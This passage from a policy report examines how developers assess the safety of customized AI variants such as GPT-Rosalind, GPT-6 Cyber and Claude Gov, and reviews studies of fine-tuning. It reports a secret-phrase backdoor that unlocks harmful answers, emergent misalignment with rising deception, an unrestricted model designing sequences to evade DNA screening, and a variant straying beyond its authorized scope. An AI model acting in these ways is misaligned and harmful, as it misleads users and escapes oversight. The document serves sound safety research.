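The new assessment was useful because a client who judged the less restricted GPT-Rosalind-6 by Astra's raw score would have badly underestimated what it could do. On the biorisk knowledge test, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%, Infobae reports. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly, against 63.3% for Astra. The models have the same knowledge, so the 15-point gap almost certainly comes from the refusals.

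OpenAI corrects for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. With this adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. An adjusted score like this is a better basis for an inherited finding than the raw score.

Refusals may also account for part of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's lead over GPT-5.5 in June. The variant led by less than 3 points on the same test, and the June card has no refusal rates, so GPT-5.5 may have been equally capable but refused more often. Refusals are a less plausible explanation for the 9-point gain on TroubleshootingBench, though they could have contributed to it.

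Comparing scores from different cards is also risky. In June, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% on a set of tasks from working life scientists. In October, Infobae reported scores of 44.0% for that model and 61.3% for GPT-Rosalind-6 on what appears to be the same set. A reader who compared the old model's June score with the new model's October score would conclude that the new model was slightly worse, but in OpenAI's own comparison it scored 17 points higher. OpenAI may have changed the questions, the grading or the settings. A parent model's old score is therefore a safe baseline only if the developer tests the variant in the same way.

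### The August 2026 update of GPT-5.6

Developers also make smaller changes to general models, and the documents on these updates show that a company can test very little and still describe its testing clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, classified the new models as High in biology and cybersecurity but below High in AI self-improvement. Four weeks later, OpenAI put updated versions of two of them, Sol and Luna, into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in its coding and work tools. The names Sol and Luna therefore referred to different models in different products, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers only the updated versions.

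OpenAI reran the four biology tests for the High threshold, and both updated models passed the indicative level on three. For the Critical threshold, which requires a majority of three tests, the models fell short on the first two. OpenAI therefore skipped the third, on predicting how well altered shells of the virus AAV package their contents.

The reasoning for skipping the test is sound, but some clients would need the result. OpenAI reports that the July version of Sol scored 0.529 on this test, not far below the threshold of 0.600. Gene therapy companies use AAV to deliver genes to patients, and one of them might well want a variant with extra training in the skill being tested. The most useful baseline for that variant would be the score from the test OpenAI skipped.

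For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved shortly before its training ends. It relied on them because it added no training meant to improve cyber abilities between those checkpoints and the released models. The released models still inherit their findings from the checkpoints, but the versions are so similar that it is hard to object. The Sol checkpoint solved 97.06% of OpenAI's hacking challenges and completed 10 of 12 simulated attacks on a network.

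OpenAI did not run the self-improvement tests, explaining that Sol had performed much like the July version on "several intelligence evaluations", which it did not name in that passage. I think this is a better kind of reason than the one in the Rosalind card because it is based on how the finished model performed. A developer can be wrong about what training data will teach a model, and a general test might reveal the mistake.

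The safeguards stayed the same as in July, but OpenAI retested the models' refusals. Sol gave an acceptable response to 95.4% of the most severe biology prompts, up from 94.3%. It did significantly worse than an earlier ChatGPT model in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users. The framework's thresholds don't cover self-harm, but this result is a good example of a change that a company would be unlikely to find by testing only what an update was meant to change.

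Outside assessments also go out of date. SecureBio tested the original Sol before its release, and its results do not cover the August version. In the test most relevant to customized models, SecureBio asked a copy of Sol without refusals or filters to design genetic sequences that would get past DNA sellers' screening systems. The ordinary version refused this request, but the unrestricted copy set a new high score, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

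OpenAI used another kind of inheritance for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro because the underlying model is the same. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the additional computation could materially affect the risk. This rule is sensible for any variant that differs from its parent only in its settings, provided someone makes that judgment for each area.

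### The cyber variants and their missing cards

OpenAI's record on cybersecurity variants is less consistent. It announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on April 14, 2026, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, a post about expanding its access program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026), the variant refuses less than GPT-5.4 and has abilities the standard version lacks, such as analysing compiled software for weaknesses. OpenAI told 9to5Mac that it fine-tuned the model for "additional cyber capabilities" and therefore restricted it to the highest tier of verified users.

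OpenAI had deliberately increased GPT-5.4-Cyber's ability in cybersecurity, a field where it already treated its leading models as High. By the reasoning it used for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 seven weeks later, this was the area to test again and report on. But no separate system card has turned up for GPT-5.4-Cyber or the later GPT-5.5-Cyber. One may exist, and OpenAI may have tested both models without publishing the results. The announcement was not much help to outsiders either. The software developer Simon Willison found it "difficult to follow" in a post the same day (Willison, 2026).

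OpenAI may have thought that controlling access mattered more. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets to use them. Verification works well enough when access is the only difference. For example, OpenAI compares how GPT-5.5 handles a request to write an exploit for a published vulnerability, which the default version declines, directing users to the access program. Nothing in that comparison requires a second model. But GPT-5.4-Cyber was a changed model, and we can't learn how much it changed by checking a customer's identity.

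Two later variants have at least a published rating. OpenAI classified GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Cyber had its own card, but GPT-6 Cyber has one, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. Four of the eight documents on that page in late November 2026 were updates or addenda, so OpenAI now seems to publish partial assessments routinely.

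GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for authorized vulnerability research, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Astra was already classified as Critical, the framework's highest level, so the classification can't show what the extra training added, but test scores can. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the weaknesses in a test on websites, compared with 32% for Astra, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). On another test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra, with the access that OpenAI gives to defenders, refused them all.

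The second comparison is mostly about refusals. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the variant beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". The variant is therefore also more capable, and Astra's assessment would have understated its abilities even though the two models have the same rating.

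OpenAI also changed the safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber. API requests must come from approved networks by default, and the company checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do. According to OpenAI figures reported by International Business Times Australia, the variant strayed outside its authorized scope in 0.07% of test runs without special instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. ETV Bharat reports that the industrial security company Dragos also tested the model in a mock power plant, where it found two unknown vulnerabilities in engineering software, and that OpenAI then refined the safeguards.

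### From a product to a private order

OpenAI's system cards show that a developer can test a variant selectively, state which findings it inherits from its base model, and publish the result in a few pages. The objection that nobody could assess customized models individually is therefore much weaker for those a developer's own staff build.

Every variant with a card here is a product for many customers. Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific are all clients of GPT-Rosalind, Infobae reports, and a single assessment covers them all. OpenAI can spread the cost, and it has a commercial reason to publish because some of the same documents advertise the model's skill at chemistry. It also doesn't have to reveal anything about a particular client. With a private order, one client would have to justify the whole cost, and both parties might prefer to keep the model's existence secret.

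Suppose our drug company asks OpenAI to train GPT-Rosalind further on its ten years of notebooks. OpenAI could probably inherit the self-improvement finding again after a quick check of the model's general abilities. It could not do the same for chemistry, because the new data would be closely related to the risk. The Rosalind card also provides little evidence about chemical weapons, since all six of its tests are about biology. In the August update, OpenAI says that it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the combined category. That is defensible for a general model, because biological threats could do more damage, but it would be a poor basis for clearing a variant trained on a decade of failed syntheses. OpenAI would need to add a chemistry test and run it on both GPT-Rosalind and the new variant. The drug company could ask for those scores in its contract.

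## Client variants with little or no published assessment

The public evidence on how Anthropic tested Claude Gov, its models for US national security agencies, consists of one sentence in a product announcement, a few paragraphs in a lawsuit and some press reports. Even less evidence exists for most models made for one client or a closed group. No system card appears to be public for Claude Gov, or for GPT-4b micro, a protein-design model that OpenAI built with a single biotechnology company. Both developers may have tested these models thoroughly without publishing the results.

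### What Anthropic said about testing Claude Gov

Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models in June 2025. They "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Agencies were already using the models, which only people working in classified environments could access. A person familiar with the product said the models could run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*.

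Anthropic listed four improvements: the models refuse less when handling classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better. The first changes the models' willingness and the other three change their ability, so an assessment of the parent model would be weak evidence about either in the variant.

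The sentence about testing Claude Gov does not specify which tests Anthropic ran. Two weeks earlier, the company had released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a *System Card* (2025) that covers a wide range of safety tests. Anthropic later corrected the card's figures for an evaluation on impossible coding tasks. Outsiders cannot check Claude Gov's results for similar mistakes.

It is also unclear which models Anthropic tested. Anthropic did not name the parent model. Agencies already had Claude Gov two weeks after the release of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so the first versions may well have come from an older parent, and "the same" testing could then have meant an older set of tests. The word "underwent" suggests that evaluators tested the finished variants, but a company might also use it after testing the parent fully and the variant only briefly.

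The changed refusals are a harder problem because evaluators can't grade the same refusal test the same way for both models. Suppose a test includes a request to summarize a document marked secret. Declining might be a pass for a general model, but it would be the wrong response from a Claude Gov model, whose client needs help with such documents. Anthropic must have changed the expected answer, dropped such questions or accepted a lower score, and it hasn't published which.

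We would also want to know whether the extra willingness stayed within legitimate work. An analyst may need the model to explain reports about a foreign nerve agent programme, but the model should still refuse to improve the recipe. Testing that boundary probably requires new questions written for intelligence work, since the standard tests don't include them.

### Claude Gov in court filings and procurement documents

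More details came out in 2026 because of a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to most of this but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. The department designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

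Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks", which confirms that Anthropic changed the model's weights and not just its instructions or filters. The company also writes that Claude Gov models "undergo rigorous safety testing consistent with Anthropic's commitment to responsible AI". It no longer compares this testing with that of its other models. This makes the claim weaker, though the lawyers may simply have shortened it.

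Anthropic told the court that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations, threat analysis and classified documents. This is a broader description than the company gave in 2025. Either it had relaxed the refusals further since then, or its first announcement had described the changes narrowly.

In its complaint, Anthropic says it never trained or tested Claude for autonomous lethal warfare and never tested it for mass surveillance. It had no reason to test these uses because it prohibited them. But its client later wanted a contract that allowed both, so a client learns little from a claim of "rigorous safety testing" unless the developer also lists the uses it tested for.

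The government argued in March that Anthropic might disable its technology or change the model's behaviour during military operations, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Another concern was that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. AIChief, a secondary source, describes a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, then Anthropic's head of public sector. He said that Anthropic loses all access once a contractor runs Claude on an air-gapped system (one with no connection to outside networks), and that the Pentagon must approve and install any change.

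If that is right, Anthropic can't monitor use or suspend customers who break its rules, as it normally can, because the system is air-gapped. If researchers later found a dangerous ability in the model, Anthropic could warn the agency but could not withdraw the copy. Some of this is true of unmodified models too. When Amazon put the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its Top Secret cloud in January 2025, it promised not to share customers' content with model providers, according to AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AWS Top Secret* (2025). Isolation also makes a model much harder for outsiders to steal or misuse. A risk assessment of Claude Gov should weigh both the lost safeguards and the added security, and the assessment of a public model would have had little reason to consider either.

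The government's suspicion also suggests that agencies would benefit from a report on the variant. Test results showing how Claude Gov's refusals differ from its parent model's would address part of the fear about hidden restrictions. It is not public whether any agency received such a report.

Anthropic was still offering the Gov models for classified environments in late November 2026, according to its *Claude for government*. By then, one federal court had ruled a supply chain designation unlawful and another had upheld a separate one. The Gov models are easy to confuse with Claude for Government, a product for federal, state and local agencies that normally gets new Claude models shortly after their commercial release. Buyers of Claude for Government can read the system card for the model they use, while Gov model buyers can at best read the one for the parent model, if they know which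 model that is.

The procurement documents don't supply the missing assessments, because they concern FedRAMP, the US government's security authorization for cloud services, and similar military certifications. Anthropic explains that these certify the hosting service, while the model is only a software component. An agency could therefore have all the security documents and still not know whether extra training had made its model better at cyberattacks.

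### The ASL-2 limit on exceptions for governments

Before Claude Gov, Anthropic limited special permissions to its less dangerous models. In June 2024, it announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activities. The bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons remained.

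Anthropic wrote that the exceptions applied "at present" only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), its level for models that did not yet need ASL-3's stronger protections against catastrophic misuse. The two models it was then supplying to the intelligence community, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, were modest. The limit was a useful rule for client variants because it tied what a client could do to how dangerous the model was, so the exceptions would not automatically extend to a new model that reached ASL-3.

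The limit began to matter in May 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Under the published rule, a Claude Gov model based on Sonnet 4 or an older model could have received the exceptions, but one based on Opus 4 could not. We can't tell which case applies without knowing the base model.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) still included the limit in March 2026. A week earlier, the company had told the court in its complaint that an addendum to its usage policy let the government use Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence. The complaint's description of the addendum does not mention a safety level. Anthropic also describes work on offensive cyber operations and support for military operations, and says it had been willing to accept all lawful uses except two. The public list of policy exceptions therefore did not reliably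 show what the company would agree to in a contract.

By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allowed tailored government contracts if the company judged the contract's restrictions and the safeguards adequate. That clause does not mention ASL-2, but the ASL-2 limit may still have applied, because the March page contained almost the same clause and stated the limit separately.

Agencies had meanwhile gained access to much stronger models:

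- Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in the dispute, according to a June 2026 headline that accompanies Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). They must have had access before.
- In September, Anthropic's head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, said that Mythos and Opus would be available "on the high side", meaning in classified environments, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*.
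- On November 30, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to verified public sector security teams in Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

These models are very unlikely to count as ASL-2. Anthropic now uses different terms on its Transparency Hub, where it says it treats Sonnet 5.5 as having "CB-1 capabilities" and protects it against chemical and biological misuse in the same way as Opus 5. CB-1 seems to correspond to the kind of ability that ASL-3 was meant to cover.

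However, supplying a stronger model did not by itself break the rule. The rule limited exceptions to the usage policy, and an agency that uses Mythos to find flaws in its own software doesn't need an exception. It remains unknown whether agencies may use the stronger models for foreign intelligence analysis. No statement has been found in which Anthropic lifts the limit, confirms it or translates it into the new terms. The most likely explanation is that the limit lapsed in practice as Anthropic negotiated individual contracts, but the evidence for this is indirect.

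If so, that leaves the criteria Anthropic weighs case by case, including the agency's legal authorities, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the degree of democratic oversight. Anthropic also assesses "the models' suitability for the proposed use cases", which is the closest it comes to promising an assessment for a particular client. But a model can suit a task and still have a dangerous ability that the task doesn't require.

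### GPT-4b micro and Retro Biosciences

OpenAI built GPT-4b micro to redesign proteins, and worked on it with Retro Biosciences, a startup that studies ageing. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), the company took a scaled-down version of GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences but also on biological text and data about the three-dimensional structure of proteins. OpenAI paired many of the sequences with descriptions, related sequences and lists of proteins that interact with them, so scientists could use similar information in a prompt to ask for a protein with particular properties.

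Retro used the model on the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn adult cells into stem cells but normally convert fewer than 0.1% of them. The company first asked the model for new versions of one factor, SOX2. More than 30% of the suggestions it screened beat the natural protein at producing signs of stem cell conversion, although they differed from it by more than 100 of its 317 amino acids on average. For a second protein, KLF4, the success rate was close to 50%. In laboratory dishes, the redesigned proteins together produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem cell markers as the natural proteins did.

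This result is impressive, but markers measured in a dish are far from a treatment. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* noted that outside scientists could not check the first claims because the two companies had not yet published their research. OpenAI later reported that the finding held up across several donors, cell types and delivery methods.

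OpenAI's August 2025 account does not mention a biological risk assessment, and none has turned up elsewhere. The company says only that it developed the model for research and has not made it broadly available.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's framework required an assessment. The laboratory finding dates from early 2025, when the 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework still applied. That version called for new evaluations after a non-trivial change in capability, which the training clearly caused, but OpenAI wrote the rule with large general models in mind. Footnote 6 of version 2 would ordinarily exempt the model unless there was reason to expect a significant gain. Retro's results are a very good reason to expect one in protein design, but they are much weaker evidence about the High threshold, which concerns helping novices make known threats.

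There is a decent argument for leaving a model like GPT-4b micro out of the frameworks. It proposes protein sequences, and a novice who received one would still need to make the protein, test it and find a way to use it. Retro had its own screening laboratory and staff who knew how to use the output. Most of OpenAI's biology tests would be pointless, because they measure how well a model answers questions or corrects laboratory protocols, and GPT-4b micro wasn't built for either. If frameworks covered every small scientific model, developers would spend a lot of time on models that pose almost no risk.

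A model's small size and narrow purpose are poor reasons to exempt it when its skill is close to a dangerous one. A model that can change a third of a protein and improve its function might also help an expert redesign a toxin, perhaps into a form that screening software would not recognize. It is unknown whether GPT-4b micro could do this. OpenAI later tested GPT-Rosalind for protein design, so it would be odd to exempt a model built for that skill.

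Frameworks should cover such models but require only a light assessment. OpenAI could have checked whether the training data included toxins and dangerous viruses, tested the model on harmless stand-ins for them, and recorded who had access. This might have taken a few days, and the results might have fit in one paragraph of the August post.

An outsider with no stake in Retro should also approve the assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested $180 million in Retro, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on deployments under its framework. Nothing suggests that the investment affected any decision about GPT-4b micro.

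### Other developers' government work

The Department of War also gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements like Anthropic's, each worth up to $200 million, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's agreement called for it to identify uses and eventually design a prototype AI service for the department. It is unclear whether the other three companies trained separate models. If they supplied general models with different settings, the existing system cards would cover the models' abilities but not necessarily the new setting. No published safety assessment has turned up for a variant made under these agreements, or for a custom model that a developer built for a single large enterprise in 2025 or 2026.

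| Case | Stated by the developer | Reported by others | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | "Same rigorous safety testing" (2025); fine-tuned, with fewer refusals (2026) | Can run in top secret environments (Nextgov/FCW) | Parent model, list of tests, results, system card |
| Anthropic's exceptions for governments | Only for ASL-2 models, as of March 2026 | Parts of the NSA had used Mythos 5 (Kelley and DiMolfetta) | A statement on whether the limit still applies |
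| GPT-4b micro | Training method, laboratory results, restricted availability | First results lacked outside verification (The Decoder) | Biological risk assessment |
| Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the Department of War | — | Up to $200 million each (Anthropic) | Whether separate variants exist; any assessment of them |
| Custom models for single enterprises, 2025–2026 | — | — | Any published safety assessment |

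### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some results private. Scores by language would help readers guess which countries an agency is watching. A list of the requests Claude Gov no longer refuses would reveal something about the agency's work, and a list of the model's weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to deceive it. National security exclusions in the law exist partly for these reasons.

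Private clients may also have a lot to lose from a public report. If a drug company orders a chemistry variant, competitors could learn from the order itself which research the company is pursuing. A client that expected a public report might go to a less careful developer.

Developers can also argue that the public needs to know less about a model it can't use. A few hundred vetted analysts on a closed network are much less likely to misuse a model than millions of anonymous users. This is a strong argument about misuse, but it doesn't apply to mistakes, because if Claude Gov misreads an intercepted message, the person harmed will probably not be one of its users.

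It seems likely that these two developers published so little about testing because neither thought its policy required more. Confidentiality does not explain the omission. Anthropic had already announced that Claude Gov existed, who used it and what it did better than other models. It could have named the parent model and confirmed that it repeated the cybersecurity evaluations after the extra training without revealing much more. OpenAI named its client, Retro, described the training data and published photographs of the cells. Adding a sentence about biological risk would have revealed little else about Retro.

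### Reporting without exposing a client

The least intrusive option is an aggregate count. In each Risk Report, Anthropic could state how many client variants it supplied, how many it re-evaluated, and how many crossed a threshold that their parent models had not. This would show outsiders how often a developer relies on the parent model's assessment, which they currently cannot see. Anthropic could promise to publish the count in the Frontier Safety Roadmaps that its scaling policy now requires. In these, it sets public goals and grades its own progress, although it does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

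Exact counts could still expose a client if there are very few variants. If the total rose from three to four in the same half-year that an agency announced a contract, readers could guess that the new variant was for that agency. A range such as "one to five", or a yearly total, would mostly avoid this. The developer would also have to define "variant". Otherwise it could lower the count by calling some variants configurations.

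Review by a government institute would provide much better evidence about an individual model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests of the company's safeguards by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2024, Anthropic and the Department of Energy also evaluated a model in a Top Secret environment, which the company calls a first for a frontier AI developer. An institute could examine a client variant in a similar environment and publish only the date, the areas it tested and whether the model had crossed a threshold.

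Independence is the difficulty in reviewing Claude Gov, since the American government would be both the client and the reviewer. An institute might be reluctant to criticize a model that a powerful agency wanted, or might be too hard on a developer that the government was fighting in court. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had export controls on two of Anthropic's models in mid-2026. The British institute is further from these pressures, but an American agency may not want to show it a model trained for classified work. Independence is a much smaller problem for a private client's variant, because a government institute has no stake in the order.

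Developers can also report assessment results to the client alone. Anthropic already offers enterprise customers an outside firm's letter on its security controls under a non-disclosure agreement, and it directs agencies to FedRAMP for fuller documents. It could provide a variant's capability scores in the same way. The public would not see the scores, but the client would know how capable the variant was in testing, and an inspector or a court could ask for them later.

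## Experiments on how further training changes risk

Experiments since 2023 show that a developer often can't rely on an assessment of the original model to predict what a customized version will refuse. There is less evidence on how further training affects dangerous capabilities, which matter more when a version is trained on a client's specialist data.

### Lost refusals and gained capability

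After fine-tuning, a model's score on an ordinary test can rise because it refuses less or because it has become more capable. If a parent model scores 45 on a test of dangerous chemistry and a client variant scores 60, fine-tuning may have added chemistry knowledge, or it may have reduced refusals on questions the parent could already answer.

Evaluators can check whether a variant has gained capabilities by testing a version of the parent without refusals. If that version scores 60, the same as the variant, the variant has probably learned nothing new that the test measures. The developer can then keep relying on a capability evaluation that it ran without refusals, but not on its assessment of the safeguards. If that assessment found that the parent refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon, the finding doesn't apply to the client's variant.

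If the variant scores 72 without refusals, the capability finding is out of date too. The safeguards may then be inadequate even if the variant still refuses every request the original model refused, because the developer chose them for a weaker model.

### Harmless training data and refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that got a 5.

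After one pass of training on Alpaca, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories, so a variant could pass a spot check on one subject and fail on another. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 20%, still far above the original 5.5%.

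Deliberate attacks did much more damage. Qi and colleagues produced a model that looked almost safe in the ordinary test, with a rate of 4.2%, but reached 63.3% when the request included a secret phrase. An honest client would have no reason to do this, but a developer that lets strangers supply the training data can't treat a good score on a refusal test as proof that the model is safe.

How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends partly on chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the same two collections. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices in training, and tested 150 saved versions of the models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful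 in every combination of model and data. But in the most extreme case, the same data and settings produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A developer that tests a trial version and then retrains the model for delivery could therefore give the client a noticeably less safe model than the one it tested.

Fraser and colleagues also had Llama write its own answers to the training questions, then trained it on those. Harmfulness rose much less, which suggests that most of the increase comes from new material rather than from the training process itself. This is a concern for client variants because a client's private data is likely to be less familiar to the model than a public dataset.

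The same researchers got the opposite result with GPT-4o-mini, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The tuned models were safer than the original on average, though their scores varied a lot. According to the service's log, OpenAI checked each new model against its usage policies before enabling it, and the researchers infer that OpenAI had built protections into the service. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of their test questions, and they had to drop ten of the 440 questions for part of the work. The protections were incomplete, since the tuned models sometimes produced more toxic text than the original when they did answer a hateful request.

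These experiments used general instructions, which a client would rarely pay a developer to teach. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, came closer to commercial practice by choosing training settings according to how well the model learned its task. They trained four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, then tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts. The table shows some of the results for the most accurate version of each model.

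| Model and training task | Correct answers, before and after | Harmful responses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, science questions with reasoning | 26.1% → 55.4% | 9.4% → 10.8% |
| Llama-8B, science questions with reasoning | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Qwen-4B, school mathematics | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen-4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |

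The models got better at their tasks in every row, while harmfulness rose in some and fell in others. The last row is probably misleading because the automated judge marked many meaningless replies as harmful. The training had taught Qwen-4B to answer with a single letter, and it often did the same with unsafe requests.

The results also depended on the test used. After training on mathematics, Llama-8B was less harmful than the original model on one set of prompts and more harmful on another. A developer that tells a client that refusals are unchanged should therefore name the test it used. Protecting refusals can also make the model less useful. One method of protecting them lowered Llama-1B's accuracy on the science questions by at least 8 points.

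These results are too mixed for the developer to predict whether a variant's refusals will survive, so it should test them on the exact version the client will receive. Running a few hundred prompts with an automated judge takes little time compared with weeks of custom training, but someone should also read a sample of the replies to catch mistakes like those in the last row.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

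Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, and published their results in *Nature* in January 2026. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Tests of refusals can miss this behavior because it can occur in response to innocent questions, which a model has no reason to refuse.

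It is unclear how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model on insecure code and on secure code, then compared how the copies completed 240 neutral sentences. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

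Misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. OpenAI's service didn't allow the researchers to stop GPT-4o's training early, but making each training step much smaller removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is preventable, but their results support this much better for code than for medicine. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of the skill. They also warn that a defence ministry could fine-tune a model to refuse less and end up with one that deceives its users. That resembles the purpose of Claude Gov, but they did not test this kind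 of training. Their models became misaligned after training on bad code or bad advice.

A later benchmark suggests that ordinary client data is much less likely to cause the problem. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested them on 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. A bank's customer-service records or a drug company's notebooks should resemble the control data more than the harmful data, unless they contain many examples of bad conduct.

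The benchmark measures the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to size. The largest model had only 70 billion parameters, so this doesn't rule out a stronger effect in much larger ones. But the most affected model had 14 billion, so it's unlikely that small models are generally safe. These results may differ from Schreiber and Goldstein's results for code because of the training data, since their medical data also affected every model.

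Answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks changed least, by no more than 0.176 on average for any model. Deception rose in all eight models, though barely in one. A client variant affected in this way might therefore be more likely to mislead its own users than to help someone build a weapon. The frameworks' thresholds are mostly about help with weapons, but an intelligence analyst or a lawyer would have good reason to worry about being misled.

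A short test can easily miss such changes. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the field's usual eight questions, although Domingues and colleagues measured an increase of 0.18 in discrimination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which three methods reduced misalignment, but what remained appeared only in certain contexts, some of them harmless. A variant could therefore behave well in a standard test and badly in a client's actual use, so testers should include prompts that resemble the client's real work.

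Developers may eventually be able to predict which variants will misbehave. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. They describe the effect as uneven across questions. A developer would need much more evidence before relying on such a prediction to skip a test.

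### Measuring a gain in dangerous capability

Researchers who train models for a particular field usually measure how useful the models become without checking whether they also become more dangerous. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI in cyber investigations, notes that the fine-tuning papers it covers report better performance but do not examine how the same training could help an attacker.

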